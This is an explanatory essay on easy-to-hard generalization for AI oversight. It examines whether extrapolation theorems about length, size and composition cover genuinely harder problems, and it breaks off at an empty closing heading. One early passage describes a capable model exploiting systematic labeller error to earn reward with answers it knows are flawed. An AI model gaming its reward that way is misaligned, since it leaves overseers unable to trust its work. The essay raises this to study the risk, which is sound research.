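# Whether harder problems differ from easy ones in ways that extrapolation theory covers

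## Training on easy problems to supervise hard ones

The oversight problem is how to train and check an AI system on tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge. One proposed solution is to train the system only on easier problems, where people know the right answers, and rely on it to apply what it learned to hard ones. Researchers call this kind of success easy-to-hard generalization. Some theorems show that a neural network, under stated conditions, gives right answers on inputs larger or longer than any it met in training. These theorems help with oversight only if hard problems are, roughly, bigger versions of easy ones, and it is far from obvious that they are.

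### Why labels fail on hard problems

A label is the answer that training treats as correct, such as the word "bus" for a photograph or a person's judgment that one chatbot reply is better than another. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for turning a raw language model into an assistant, relies on such judgments. It works because people can usually judge an answer more quickly than they can write one, but it stops working when they can no longer judge the answers. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) wrote that progress in AI lets it attempt harder tasks but does not increase the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate.

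Anthropic's *Recommendations for technical AI safety research directions*, a list of open problems from the company's alignment researchers, distinguishes between noise, systematic error and cost in labels. Labels are noisy when experts agree that a problem has a right answer but disagree about what it is. They are expensive when only a specialist or an experiment can supply them. Both problems already occur in university science. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that people who have doctorates or are studying for them can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong, even though all the problems have objective answers.

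Developers can remove much of the noise in labels by paying for more of them and averaging. Systematic error is worse because it remains however many labels they collect, and a capable model can learn it. Anthropic compares this to a student who is cleverer than the teacher marking the tests. The student may learn to write whatever earns high marks, including answers the student knows are flawed. Training rewards R, the approval of fallible people, while the developers want R*, actual correctness. A model that can predict the difference R − R* can exploit it to earn reward.

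Whole fields can share an error of this sort. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light must travel through. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 dislodged the belief. A panel of physicists asked in 1880 to label the statement "light needs a medium" would probably have been nearly unanimous in giving it the wrong label.

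### A research question and a bug

An oversight target is a problem whose answer or solution an overseer wants judged correctly but cannot reliably label. Some oversight targets are open research questions. For example, an AI agent might run an experiment and report that a newly trained model is honest. The experiment measured honesty only in the situations its designer thought of, so somebody has to decide how far the result applies to untested situations. There is no answer key for that decision, and reasonable experts may differ. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes the same point about alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend) as a whole, where what counts as correct work is itself a hard question and ground truth is often missing.

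Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, where one can verify success, from "fuzzy" ones that lack clear criteria, and they count proving a mathematical result as crisp. A proof that a computer can check line by line has a reliable label however hard it was to find. For fuzzy tasks, science has mostly relied on later experiments to expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will catch a mistaken judgement that an AI system is safe in time, since the correction may come only after someone has deployed the system.

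The other oversight target is a subtle bug in a computer program. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT was asked to write a Python function that opens a file at a given location and refuses anything outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's function tested whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". This looks right and works for ordinary requests, but the function would also open files in a directory called "/safedir_old", because their paths start with the same characters. A symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, can defeat the check too.

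People miss such things even under good conditions. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in model-written code and had other contractors review it. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and spent a median of around fifty minutes on each item. They still caught substantially fewer of the planted bugs than the company's models did. The models also identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless", so bad labels had already entered training. Autonomous coding systems also quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*.

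### Using only the labels one can trust

A trusted label is an answer known to be right by means that don't depend on the model being trained, such as a textbook solution, a checked proof, or the outcome of an experiment. Easy-to-hard training uses only trusted labels. In weak-to-strong training, by contrast, a less capable overseer labels the hard problems themselves and makes some mistakes, and the developers hope that the stronger model will do better than its labels.

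Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran a typical experiment in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They provided solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. This split imitates a world with many solved problems and some important unsolved ones, and they compare the level 4 and 5 questions to the Millennium Prize Problems. They state that they assume human supervision is high quality on the easy problems.

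Training on easy problems can produce a solver, a model that generates solutions, or a judge, a model that decides whether a given solution is right. Sun and colleagues trained both on the easy levels and used the judge to pick out or reward the solver's better attempts at the hard ones, reasoning that it is easier to evaluate a solution than to generate one. For oversight, the judge matters at least as much as the solver, because an overseer who receives a research result or a block of code mostly wants to know whether to accept it.

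Results so far have been mixed. Hase and colleagues found that easy data usually gave 70 to 100% of the benefit of hard data on school and college questions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found no technique that performed reliably once the data had some awkward features of real use. All these experiments score methods using correct answers to the hard problems, which nobody has for a task truly beyond human ability. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own set-up.

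Bowkis and colleagues conclude that we cannot directly measure generalization to a task if we cannot evaluate performance on it. In their view, we can either get better at evaluating the hard task or understand generalization well enough to predict it without looking at that task. Extrapolation theorems are attempts at the most exact form of such prediction.

### Support, interpolation and extrapolation

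Suppose a model learns addition from sums of two numbers with at most three digits each. The support of the training distribution is the set of inputs the distribution can produce, here all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. There are a million such pairs, and the training sample may contain only a few thousand of them. If 412 + 305 is not in the sample, answering it correctly is interpolation, because the pair is new to the model but inside the support. Answering 4,120 + 3,050 correctly is extrapolation, because the training distribution cannot produce that pair.

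Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, put this formally. Let 𝒳 be all the inputs of interest, 𝒟 the support, g the true function and f the trained model. The extrapolation error of f is the average loss

E[ℓ(f(x), g(x))], with x drawn from a distribution over 𝒳 \ 𝒟,

where ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from the true one and 𝒳 \ 𝒟 is everything outside the support. A model extrapolates well if this number is small. (Usage varies. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) counts a prediction as interpolation only if the input lies in the convex hull of the sampled examples, the smallest convex region containing them all.)

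Training data alone cannot determine how a model will extrapolate. If every training example adds two numbers below 1,000, the examples fit ordinary addition, but they fit equally well a rule that adds correctly when both numbers are below 1,000 and returns zero otherwise. Any reason to expect the model to learn addition rather than this other rule must come from outside the data.

Such a reason is a structural assumption, a restriction on the function to be learned that determines its values outside the support. For addition, we might assume that the same procedure applies at every position. It takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, writes down a digit, and passes on a new carry. With ten possible values for each digit and two for the carry, the procedure has only 200 cases, and three-digit sums contain all of them. Under this assumption, the short sums determine the answer to every longer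 sum. The rule that returns zero above 999 is excluded because it treats the fourth position differently from the third.

Ordinary neural networks have little built-in structure of this kind. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) says that flexible models do well inside the range of their data and badly beyond it because they make almost no assumptions about the process that generated the data. Models with the right structure can extrapolate much further. According to *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), several earlier projects with transformers, the architecture behind most language models, had extended arithmetic to two or three times the training length, with high but imperfect accuracy. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) reports models that learned binary addition from between 25 and 75 worked traces, on numbers of at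 most three digits, and then added numbers of 5,000 digits, a task of about 50 million steps. Success varied with the training schedule, and the traces showed the model the steps of the procedure as well as the answers. Still, for practical purposes, a machine can now learn to add from tiny examples and then add numbers of any length.

### The argument in three premises

It is tempting to reason from a success like this to oversight. Spelled out, the argument runs:

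1. A theorem guarantees correct extrapolation when the target function has a given structure and training covers enough cases.
2. Real hard problems differ from easy ones only in the way the theorem allows.
3. The trained model meets the theorem's conditions.

Therefore training on easy problems, with trusted labels, suffices for the hard ones.

The conclusion follows if all the premises are true. Premise 1 is mathematical, and theorems can replace it. For example, Xu and colleagues prove that a certain idealised network, given enough data, learns a linear function correctly everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin.

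Premise 3 is about a particular model and how its developers trained it, and these can differ greatly from what a theorem describes. Xu and colleagues analyse an idealised network that is infinitely wide. *Position Coupling* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer able to add extremely long numbers exists, but not that training will find it. Developers can try to make the premise hold by choosing another architecture or broadening the training data, and they can test the model on longer sums, where trusted labels are easy to get.

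Premise 2, the one at issue, is a claim about problems, so improving the model cannot make it true. The premise holds for judging whether an experiment shows honesty if that task is essentially a longer version of judgements that people can already label. It fails if the task requires an idea that none of the easy problems involved, and then even a correct theorem about a model that fits it perfectly does not apply.

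### An adder asked about prime numbers

The adding machine shows how that can happen. Suppose that a theorem about addition is true and that the model meets all its conditions, so it adds numbers of any length without error. Suppose we then give it a way to answer yes or no and ask whether 91 is prime.

The number 91 has two digits, so it is smaller than many of the numbers in training. But the question is now whether some smaller number other than 1 divides it exactly (7 does, thirteen times), and the training sums never required the notion of a divisor. Premises 1 and 3 are still true, but they give no reason to trust the model's answer.

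Even a model with a complete command of addition could not define the primes in terms of addition alone. No formula, however long, picks them out using only addition, equality and the logical words "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". Any property of whole numbers that such a formula defines is eventually periodic, which means that beyond some point, adding a fixed number p to a number with the property gives another number with the property. If the primes were eventually periodic, one could take a prime q beyond that point and add p to it q times, and the result would have to be prime. But the result is q + qp = q(1 + p), which is divisible by q.

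That result concerns formulas, and programs can do more. Someone who had the adder could run it in a loop to multiply, since multiplication is repeated addition, and then try divisors one after another. But the loop and the idea of trying divisors would have to come from somewhere other than the sums. A language model might well have learned both from the text it was trained on before the easy problems; Hase and colleagues suspect that easy examples work largely by drawing out knowledge the model already has. So when premise 2 fails, the model may still answer correctly, but the overseer no longer has the guarantee and needs some other reason to believe the answer.

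We can prove that premise 2 fails for primes because addition and primality both have exact definitions that we can compare. Nobody has an equally exact definition of what makes an experiment good evidence of honesty, or of everything that can go wrong in a function that opens files.

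## What extrapolation theorems let grow and what they hold fixed

There are proofs that some networks trained on small cases give right answers when the input contains larger numbers, is longer, is more deeply nested, or combines known ingredients in new ways. Each of these kinds of change is a covered axis, meaning that some theorem guarantees extrapolation along it. Each guarantee holds only for a particular task and kind of network, so a theorem about length may not apply to hard problems even if they are longer than easy ones.

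Each theorem also takes some things as given, called its primitives, such as the operation of counting or the set of colours in a collection of pictures. Premise 2 holds only if a hard problem is bigger in a way that the theorem allows and is made of the same primitives as the easy ones.

### Larger numbers

The simplest results concern networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. The creases let it follow a curve inside the range of the training data, but outside that range there are soon no more creases. Xu and colleagues proved that, in an idealised network with two layers and infinitely many units, the slope of the output approaches a constant as the input moves away from the origin in any direction v. At the point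 tv, the slope is within ε of that constant once t is of the order of 1/ε. In experiments, the outputs of ordinary finite networks also straightened out, almost at the edge of the training data.

Suppose such a network learns y = x² almost perfectly from inputs between −1 and 1. Beyond 1, its output soon follows a straight line. If the line keeps the curve's slope at 1, it is 2x − 1. The network then outputs 3 instead of 4 at x = 2 and 19 instead of 100 at x = 10, and its error is (x − 1)². Another slope would change these figures, but the gap between a parabola and any straight line eventually grows like x². Training on inputs up to 10 only moves the point where the error starts. If the line keeps the curve's slope at 10, it is 20x − 100, which gives 1,900 at x = 100 instead of 10,000.

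Xu and colleagues found that these networks also failed to extrapolate cosines and square roots. But the networks could extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which has a kink at zero yet is linear along every ray from the origin.

For a linear target, the straightening does no harm. The network only has to learn the right slope in every direction, so its training inputs have to cover every direction from the origin. They don't if one input feature is always positive in training or never varies, and in experiments with such data the errors were much larger. Xu and colleagues compare this to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts.

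Curved targets come within reach if someone builds the curve into the network. A two-layer network whose units square their input extrapolated a quadratic target well. (A four-layer one did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.) Finding the shortest path through a network of roads is a more useful example. The classic algorithm repeatedly updates the distance to each place u by the rule

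d(u) = the minimum, over neighbours v, of d(v) + w(v, u),

where w(v, u) is the length of the road from v to u. If the architecture already takes a minimum over neighbours, the trained part only has to learn to add, which is linear, and the model copes with larger maps and longer roads. If the architecture sums over neighbours instead, the trained part has to imitate the minimum, and extrapolation fails.

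Xu and colleagues did something similar with bodies moving under gravity. A model given masses, positions and velocities extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. They then added an input for each pair of bodies that already contained the inverse-square law. This gave the model no new information, but it left only linear steps to learn, in effect adding up the forces, and extrapolation improved.

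### Longer inputs

A transformer reads strings of symbols, and in use these may be longer than any it was trained on. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) identified a class of tasks for which success on short strings must eventually carry over to long ones. They describe many of these tasks with C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs correspond to calculations a transformer can do the same way at every length. Each line of a program computes a truth value or a count at every position. A line can check which symbol stands at a position, count the positions so far that meet a condition, add, subtract or compare counts, and join truth values with "and" and "not". A fuller version can also look back a fixed distance and distinguish, for example, odd positions from even ones.

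Checking whether brackets balance is a task inside the class. The string "(()())" balances, while "())(" does not, although it has two brackets of each kind. Five lines are enough:

1. *Opening*: count the "(" so far.
2. *Closing*: count the ")" so far.
3. *Bad*: true if Closing is greater than Opening.
4. *Faults*: count the positions so far where Bad is true.
5. *Accept*: at the last position, true if Faults is 0 and Opening equals Closing.

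On "())(" the program runs as follows.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad | no | no | yes | no |
| Faults | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At the end the two totals agree, but Faults is 1, so the program rejects the string. The same five lines work for a million brackets nested to any depth, so length and nesting depth can grow together.

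PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of a's and b's contains an even number of a's, lies outside the class. C-RASP can count the a's, but it can only add, subtract and compare counts, and no program built from those operations can distinguish even from odd for counts of every size. If the string contains only a's, C-RASP can do the task, because the number of a's equals the position of the last symbol and C-RASP can distinguish odd positions from even ones.

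Huang and colleagues connect programs to trained networks through a hypothetical model called a limit transformer. It has a fixed number of layers and finite precision but accepts inputs of any length. In the version relevant here, it can treat positions differently only in a repeating pattern or according to how close together they are. Every program in the fuller version of C-RASP has a matching limit transformer of this kind.

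The training is idealised too. For each length n, it selects a transformer that can read n symbols, agrees with the target on every string of length up to n/2, and has nearly the lowest penalty among such transformers. The penalty rises with the number of layers, the precision, the size of the weights and the attention between distant positions. By the theorem, if the target has a limit transformer of the permitted kind, then for every n above some length N₀, the selected transformer is right on every string up to length n, twice the maximum training length.

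The proof works by elimination. Because the penalty stays bounded, there are only finitely many distinct candidate algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some string, so once the training strings are long enough to expose a mistake by every wrong algorithm, only right ones remain.

In practice, a model trains on a sample of the data and may never reach the lowest penalty, but the class still predicts the results well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. Their tasks included 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of these languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised to the longer strings on the 13 languages with programs but not on the other four.

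Copying an arbitrary string also lies outside the class, because too little information can pass from one half of the input to the other. Suppose Alice holds the first N symbols and Bob the next N. For any task in the class, Alice can tell Bob all he needs in about C log N bits, where C does not depend on N. Her message is essentially a fixed number of totals of up to N, each of which takes about log N bits. But to check that his half is identical to hers, Bob needs her entire half. If each half has 1,000 binary symbols, that takes 1,000 bits, while each total takes roughly 10.

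A similar argument excludes the addition of long numbers from the guarantee for transformers that use ordinary position markers and see only the problem and its answer. Models have learned to add 5,000-digit numbers, but they trained on step-by-step traces of the procedure. Whether the guarantee covers a task can therefore depend on the training method.

### How long the training examples must be

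The theorem gives no value for N₀, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no general method can calculate one. Suppose we know the target has a program of at most c symbols. There are finitely many such programs, and for any two that define different tasks, there is a shortest string that distinguishes them. Training has to reach the length of the longest of these strings. If a computer could calculate a bound on this length from c, it could also decide whether two programs define the same task by running both on every string up to the bound. In particular, it could decide whether a given program accepts any string at all.

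But a C-RASP program can encode a system of polynomial equations, with the number of x's in the string standing for the value of x. The program accepts some string exactly when the equations have a solution in non-negative whole numbers. No algorithm can decide whether such equations have solutions, which is the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem. So the training length needed in the worst case grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. This is already true of programs whose counts nest two deep, as Faults does in the bracket program. A particular task may still need only short examples, as the experiments suggest, but we can't determine how short from the size of its program.

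Yang and colleagues also found a bound for a restricted fragment, which can add counts and compare the total with a fixed number but cannot subtract one count from another. The fragment matches transformers that store all their numbers at one fixed precision, as real hardware does. Training on strings whose length is exponential in the size of the program is enough, and in the worst case shorter strings are not. The fragment cannot express tasks that compare two growing counts, such as checking whether brackets nested to any depth are balanced.

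Even inside the fragment, a guarantee may require too many training examples to be useful. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a version of PARITY that accepts only strings with at most k a's. For any fixed k this has a C-RASP program, since the program can list the allowed counts 0, 2, 4 and so on. Yet transformers fail to generalize to longer strings even at k = 50. The paper reduces the known bound on the number of training examples from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the program, which for this task still allows for a number exponential in k. Checking only that a string has more than k a's needs a number of examples polynomial in k, and transformers did much better at it.

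A task's appearance also doesn't show whether the guarantee holds. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) compares strings made by chaining the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" in any order with strings made the same way from "ab" and "aabb". Transformers extend one of these patterns to longer strings far better than the other. The paper gives an exact test for whether C-RASP can express any given regular language. The test needs a complete formal description of the task, which nobody has for judging a research result.

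### New symbols in old roles

The theorems so far assume a fixed alphabet. Real problems introduce new names as they grow, since a longer program has more variables and a larger warehouse has more crates. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) extends the theory to this case with a language called C\*-RASP. Its alphabet has a finite part, whose symbols have individual meanings, and an unlimited part, whose symbols serve as names. A C\*-RASP program can check whether two names match, but its behavior cannot depend on which names they are.

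The theorem is applied to judging whether a plan is valid. A planning domain fixes the kinds of action, such as picking up and putting down, and each problem adds its own objects, starting position and goal. For some domains, but not others, the theorem predicts that a transformer trained on short plans with few objects will correctly judge longer plans with more objects. The extended language cannot express PARITY either.

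The theorem covers new names only in roles that appeared in training. A plan may lift, move and stack crate 57 because training included those actions on crate 3, and the same rule applies to every crate. The theorem does not cover a plan containing an action called "weld" that was absent from training, because actions belong to the finite part of the alphabet and nothing in the data determines what welding does.

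In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) label the positions in a string with an ordered series of names. During training they start the series at a random point, so a short example may use names 1 to 20 or names 41 to 60. The model has therefore been trained on every name in a long string, though never on so many at once.

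### New combinations

Suppose ten couriers deliver along ten routes, and the time for a delivery is a number that depends on the courier plus a number that depends on the route:

T(i, j) = a(i) + b(j).

There are 100 pairs of courier and route, but 19 observations can settle them all. One way is to time every courier on route 1 and courier 1 on every route, which takes 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 deliveries. Any other time then follows from

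T(i, j) = T(i, 1) + T(1, j) − T(1, 1).

If courier 1 takes 30 minutes on route 1 and 45 on route 4, and courier 7 takes 36 on route 1, then courier 7 will take 36 + 45 − 30 = 51 minutes on route 4. At least 19 observations are needed. There are twenty unknown numbers, but adding a constant to every courier's number and subtracting it from every route's leaves all the times unchanged, so only 19 quantities need to be found.

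The observations also have to connect the couriers and routes. If we draw a dot for each courier and each route, and a line for each observed pair, nineteen lines suffice exactly when they join all twenty dots into one piece. If couriers 1 to 5 have worked only routes 1 to 5, and couriers 6 to 10 only routes 6 to 10, then timing all 50 of these pairs covers every courier and route but still doesn't determine the times for the other 50 pairs. We could add ten minutes to the first five couriers' numbers and subtract ten from the first five routes' numbers without changing any recorded time, but the predictions for the unrecorded pairs would shift by ten minutes.

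If an eleventh courier arrives, the records determine none of the ten new times, because they fit any value of a(11) equally well. Timing one of the new courier's deliveries determines a(11) and so the other nine times. A new level of a known factor can therefore be learned from very little data, but someone has to observe it at least once. In oversight, this means that at least one problem containing the new element needs a trusted label.

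This depends on the assumption that the effects add. If courier 7 knows a shortcut on route 4, the 19 observed deliveries won't reveal it. Without some assumption of this sort, we couldn't infer any of the 100 times from the others and would need to observe every one. The same holds for image models. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) reports that a model that builds an image by adding separate contributions can produce sensible images of combinations it never saw, and that the additive restriction was crucial to this.

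Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, extend the argument to ingredients that combine in more complicated ways. They write the target as

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)),

where each z_k describes one component, φ_k turns that description into a contribution, and C combines the contributions. Their example is a picture of two coloured shapes, one of which may cover part of the other. Here φ₁ and φ₂ draw the shapes and C lays one on top of the other.

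The training data must meet two conditions. The first, which Wiedemer and colleagues call compositional support, is that every value of each component in the test data occurs somewhere in training. The second, sufficient support, is that the training data show each component in enough different settings to reveal its whole contribution. If a square always hides the left half of a certain triangle, more data of that kind won't show what that half looks like. Formally, for each value of a component, the derivatives of C with respect to its contribution, summed over suitable training examples, must have full rank. If both conditions hold, then given some smoothness and one known starting point, a model that uses the right C and fits the training data exactly is right on every combination.

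In their experiment, one shape varied in the training pictures while the other took only one or two standard forms. They scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect reconstruction. A general-purpose network scored 0.948 on new pictures of the training kind and −0.500 over all combinations, which is worse than always answering with the average picture. A network with C built in scored 0.957 and 0.951 on the same tests. When they removed a range of horizontal positions for one shape from the training data, the overall score of the network with C built in fell only to 0.895, but a map of the errors showed that the network failed exactly in the missing range. The average score over a large test set can therefore be high even when the model fails on every case that contains something new.

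The theorem requires that C be known. Wiedemer and colleagues think this roughly holds for objects in a scene or instruments in a piece of music, but not for language, where a model has to learn how the parts combine.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for compositional generalization, with a computer-checked proof. The model's steps must match the true steps of the task, and each intermediate result must keep exactly the information the task requires. In Li's example, the task is y = (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ x₃, where ⊕ (XOR) gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they agree. Training includes every input except 100 and 110.

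A model with the right structure computes some h from x₁ and x₂, and then y from h and x₃. The training inputs 101 and 011 both give y = 0, while 001 and 111 both give y = 1. If h can take only two values, the pair 10 must have the same h as 01, and 11 the same h as 00. This determines the two missing answers, because 100 must give the same y as 010, which is 1, and 110 the same y as 000, which is 0. If h could take a third value, the model might assign it to the pair 10 and still fit all six training examples, but nothing would determine its answer to 100.

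For the "necessary" half of the result, Li assumes that a model can provably generalise only if every step in a test problem receives inputs that the same step received somewhere in training, or if some equivalent constraint holds. This assumption is reasonable because data alone never determine how to extrapolate. But it means the theorem assumes familiar steps and does not show that models cannot generalise to unfamiliar ones.

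Experiments on image recognition support this distinction. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models and varied how similar the test images were to the training images. When the test images had attribute values absent from training, no model generalised properly on any dataset. When they combined familiar values in new ways, results varied widely and mostly improved as the test combinations became more similar to the training ones.

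A model can fail on a new combination even when its ingredients are familiar. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, trained image generators on four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smile. A model that predicted continuous values produced a convincing unsmiling man with blonde hair, a combination it had never seen, while one that predicted discrete codes produced a badly distorted face from the same data. Even the continuous kind typically failed on new combinations of simple shapes when the training descriptions left out each factor 10% of the time. These are failures of premise 3, since the theory covers problems of this kind and the failures came from the models.

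### Whether any theorem supplies new primitives

Set side by side, the theorems fix quite different things, but each fixes something that the harder problems must share with the easier ones.

| What may change | What stays fixed | What training must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the inputs | A linear target, or curved operations built in by the designer | Every direction from the origin |
| Length and nesting depth | The alphabet and one program made of counts and comparisons | All strings up to an unknown length |
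| Number of names | The roles that names can play | Small sets of names, from all parts of the series |
| Combination of components | The components' values and the way they combine | Every value, in enough connected settings |

The most promising candidate for an exception is the work of Kraus and colleagues on chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps can bring a task inside the class. For PARITY, their model writes "even", "odd", "even", "odd" and so on until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input, and the last word is its answer. This only requires comparing two counts. Transformers trained with this format on examples of up to 30 symbols remained reliable at twice that length, while a more obvious way of writing out the steps failed.

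Kraus and colleagues prove that with a fixed alphabet, this help extends the guarantee only to problems that a certain class of shallow circuits can solve. With an unlimited supply of names to label places in the text, a transformer can learn, in the same idealised sense as before, to imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, for longer runs than those in its training data. Turing machines can test whether a number is prime, so the theorem covers primality, which no formula about addition can define.

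The training data must consist of correct runs of the machine in question. A model trained on a prime-testing machine's runs on small numbers will, under the theorem's conditions, continue correctly on large ones. If the training data contains only runs of an adding machine, the guarantee covers addition but not prime testing.

Training on a universal machine, which reads a program as part of its input and runs it, extends the guarantee to programs longer than any in training. One of these might be a primality test, and the model would then correctly apply a concept absent from its training. But somebody still has to write the program that defines the concept, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the model to come up with that concept on its own.

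In *Learning by Analogy*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) ask how an image model could draw a peacock eating rice if its training pictures don't include one. They answer that the model can learn from pictures of a chicken eating rice, because peacocks and chickens both have beaks. They prove that, under certain conditions, a learner can recover hidden features such as beaks from pictures and captions alone. The conditions include that the picture determines the hidden features and that probabilities vary smoothly. The model can then handle a new combination if, for each hidden feature, some training example covers the range of inputs that the feature depends on.

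This means a designer no longer has to name the primitives, which is an advance on theorems that assume them. The training examples must still use those primitives, though. If the pictures showed no beaked creature eating, the theorem would guarantee nothing about the peacock.

Finally, the primitives may come from an earlier stage of training. Xu and colleagues point out that a hard target may split into two parts, f = g ∘ h, where h turns the raw input into useful features and g is a simple function of those features. The model could learn h from large amounts of unlabelled data, including data well beyond the range of the labelled examples, and then need trusted labels only for g. They suggest this is why pretrained models often perform better on unfamiliar data, and language models are usually built in much the same way. The easy labelled problems would then not need to contain every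 concept the hard ones use, as long as the earlier text did. But applying a theorem to such a model would require knowing which features it had learned and showing that the hard problem is simple in terms of them.

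## Whether problem difficulty is one quantity

Experiments on easy-to-hard generalization usually sort problems by a difficulty score, which ranks them without showing what makes them hard. If one problem has a score of 3 and another has a score of 300, we know only that solvers do worse on the second. A covered axis is more specific because it comes with a way of building harder problems out of easy ones. For example, we can add another pair of brackets, another crate or a new pairing of courier and route while keeping the rules the same.

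Premise 2 requires an axis of difficulty, but most of the experimental evidence is about difficulty scores. That evidence would apply directly to the premise if every score tracked the same quantity and that quantity behaved like length.

### What the usual measures record

Hase and colleagues used seven measures of difficulty. Six come from people or the text: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required (from remembering up to evaluating), the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is a form of model loss. They trained small models on growing amounts of data and averaged the probability the models gave to the right answer, treating a question as harder when that average was lower.

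Llama 2, an open language model, became less accurate as difficulty rose on every one of these measures, so each captures some real aspect of difficulty. But the measures correlated only weakly with one another, so a question that is hard by one measure can be easy by another. Their values also change very differently when a problem requires an idea the solver has not met. The table includes two measures that other researchers favour, human time and item response theory.

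| Measure | What it records | Effect of an unfamiliar idea |
|---|---|---|
| School grade | When pupils usually meet such a question | Raises it, but so do longer calculations |
| Number of steps | Steps in a written solution | Adds one step, like any other |
| Answer length | Words or characters in the answer | May even shorten it |
| Human time | How long a skilled person takes | Adds the time needed to find or learn the idea |
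| Model loss | How unlikely models find the right answer | Raises it, but so does odd wording |
| Item response theory | How models do on this question and others | Raises it, but so does anything else that makes models fail |

Of the ways problems get harder, an increase in the number of steps comes closest to something extrapolation theory covers. But a step count doesn't capture how hard each step is, since "add 7" and "apply a theorem from group theory" each count as one step.

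### Two questions with the same score

Item response theory is a set of statistical methods from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, gives question i a difficulty β_i and test-taker j an ability θ_j. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_j − β_i))).

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 88% if their ability is two units higher and 12% if it is two units lower. If the test-takers are language models, the difficulty scores don't depend on anyone's opinion of what is hard.

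Consider two questions:

1. What is the sum of these forty six-digit numbers?
2. How many different necklaces of twelve black or white beads are there, if rotating a necklace does not make it a different one?

The first problem takes 39 additions, all of the same kind. The second is short for anyone who knows Burnside's lemma, which gives the answer as the average number of colourings that each of the twelve rotations leaves unchanged. The twelve counts add up to 4,224, so the answer is 4,224 / 12 = 352. Someone without the lemma might divide all 4,096 colourings by 12, which doesn't give a whole number.

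Suppose 1,000 models attempt both questions and 500 get each one right. The Rasch model must then give the two questions the same difficulty. To see why, let r_ij be 1 if model j answers question i correctly and 0 otherwise. The probability of the whole table of results is the product, over all models and questions, of

e^(r_ij(θ_j − β_i)) / (1 + e^(θ_j − β_i)).

Only the numerator depends on the results. When we multiply the numerators together, question i contributes the factor e^(−β_i S_i), where S_i is the number of models that got it right. The estimate of β_i therefore depends on how many models succeeded, not on which ones. The addition and necklace questions, which 500 models each got right, would have the same difficulty estimate even if no model got both right.

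Training on easy problems, such as adding lists of five numbers, could make a model much better at the first question but would do nothing for the necklace question. The first question takes 39 additions, so a model that performs each addition correctly 98.3% of the time gets it right about half the time (0.983³⁹ ≈ 0.51). If practice raised its reliability to 99.9% per addition, it would get the question right about 96% of the time (0.999³⁹ ≈ 0.96).

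A wrong answer key can also give a question a high difficulty score, because good models will tend to be marked wrong on it. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, cite an estimate that 6.49% of the labels in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, are wrong. The hardest tenth of a dataset may contain many mislabeled questions, and better reasoning will not help a model with those.

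### When easy data did nearly as well as hard data

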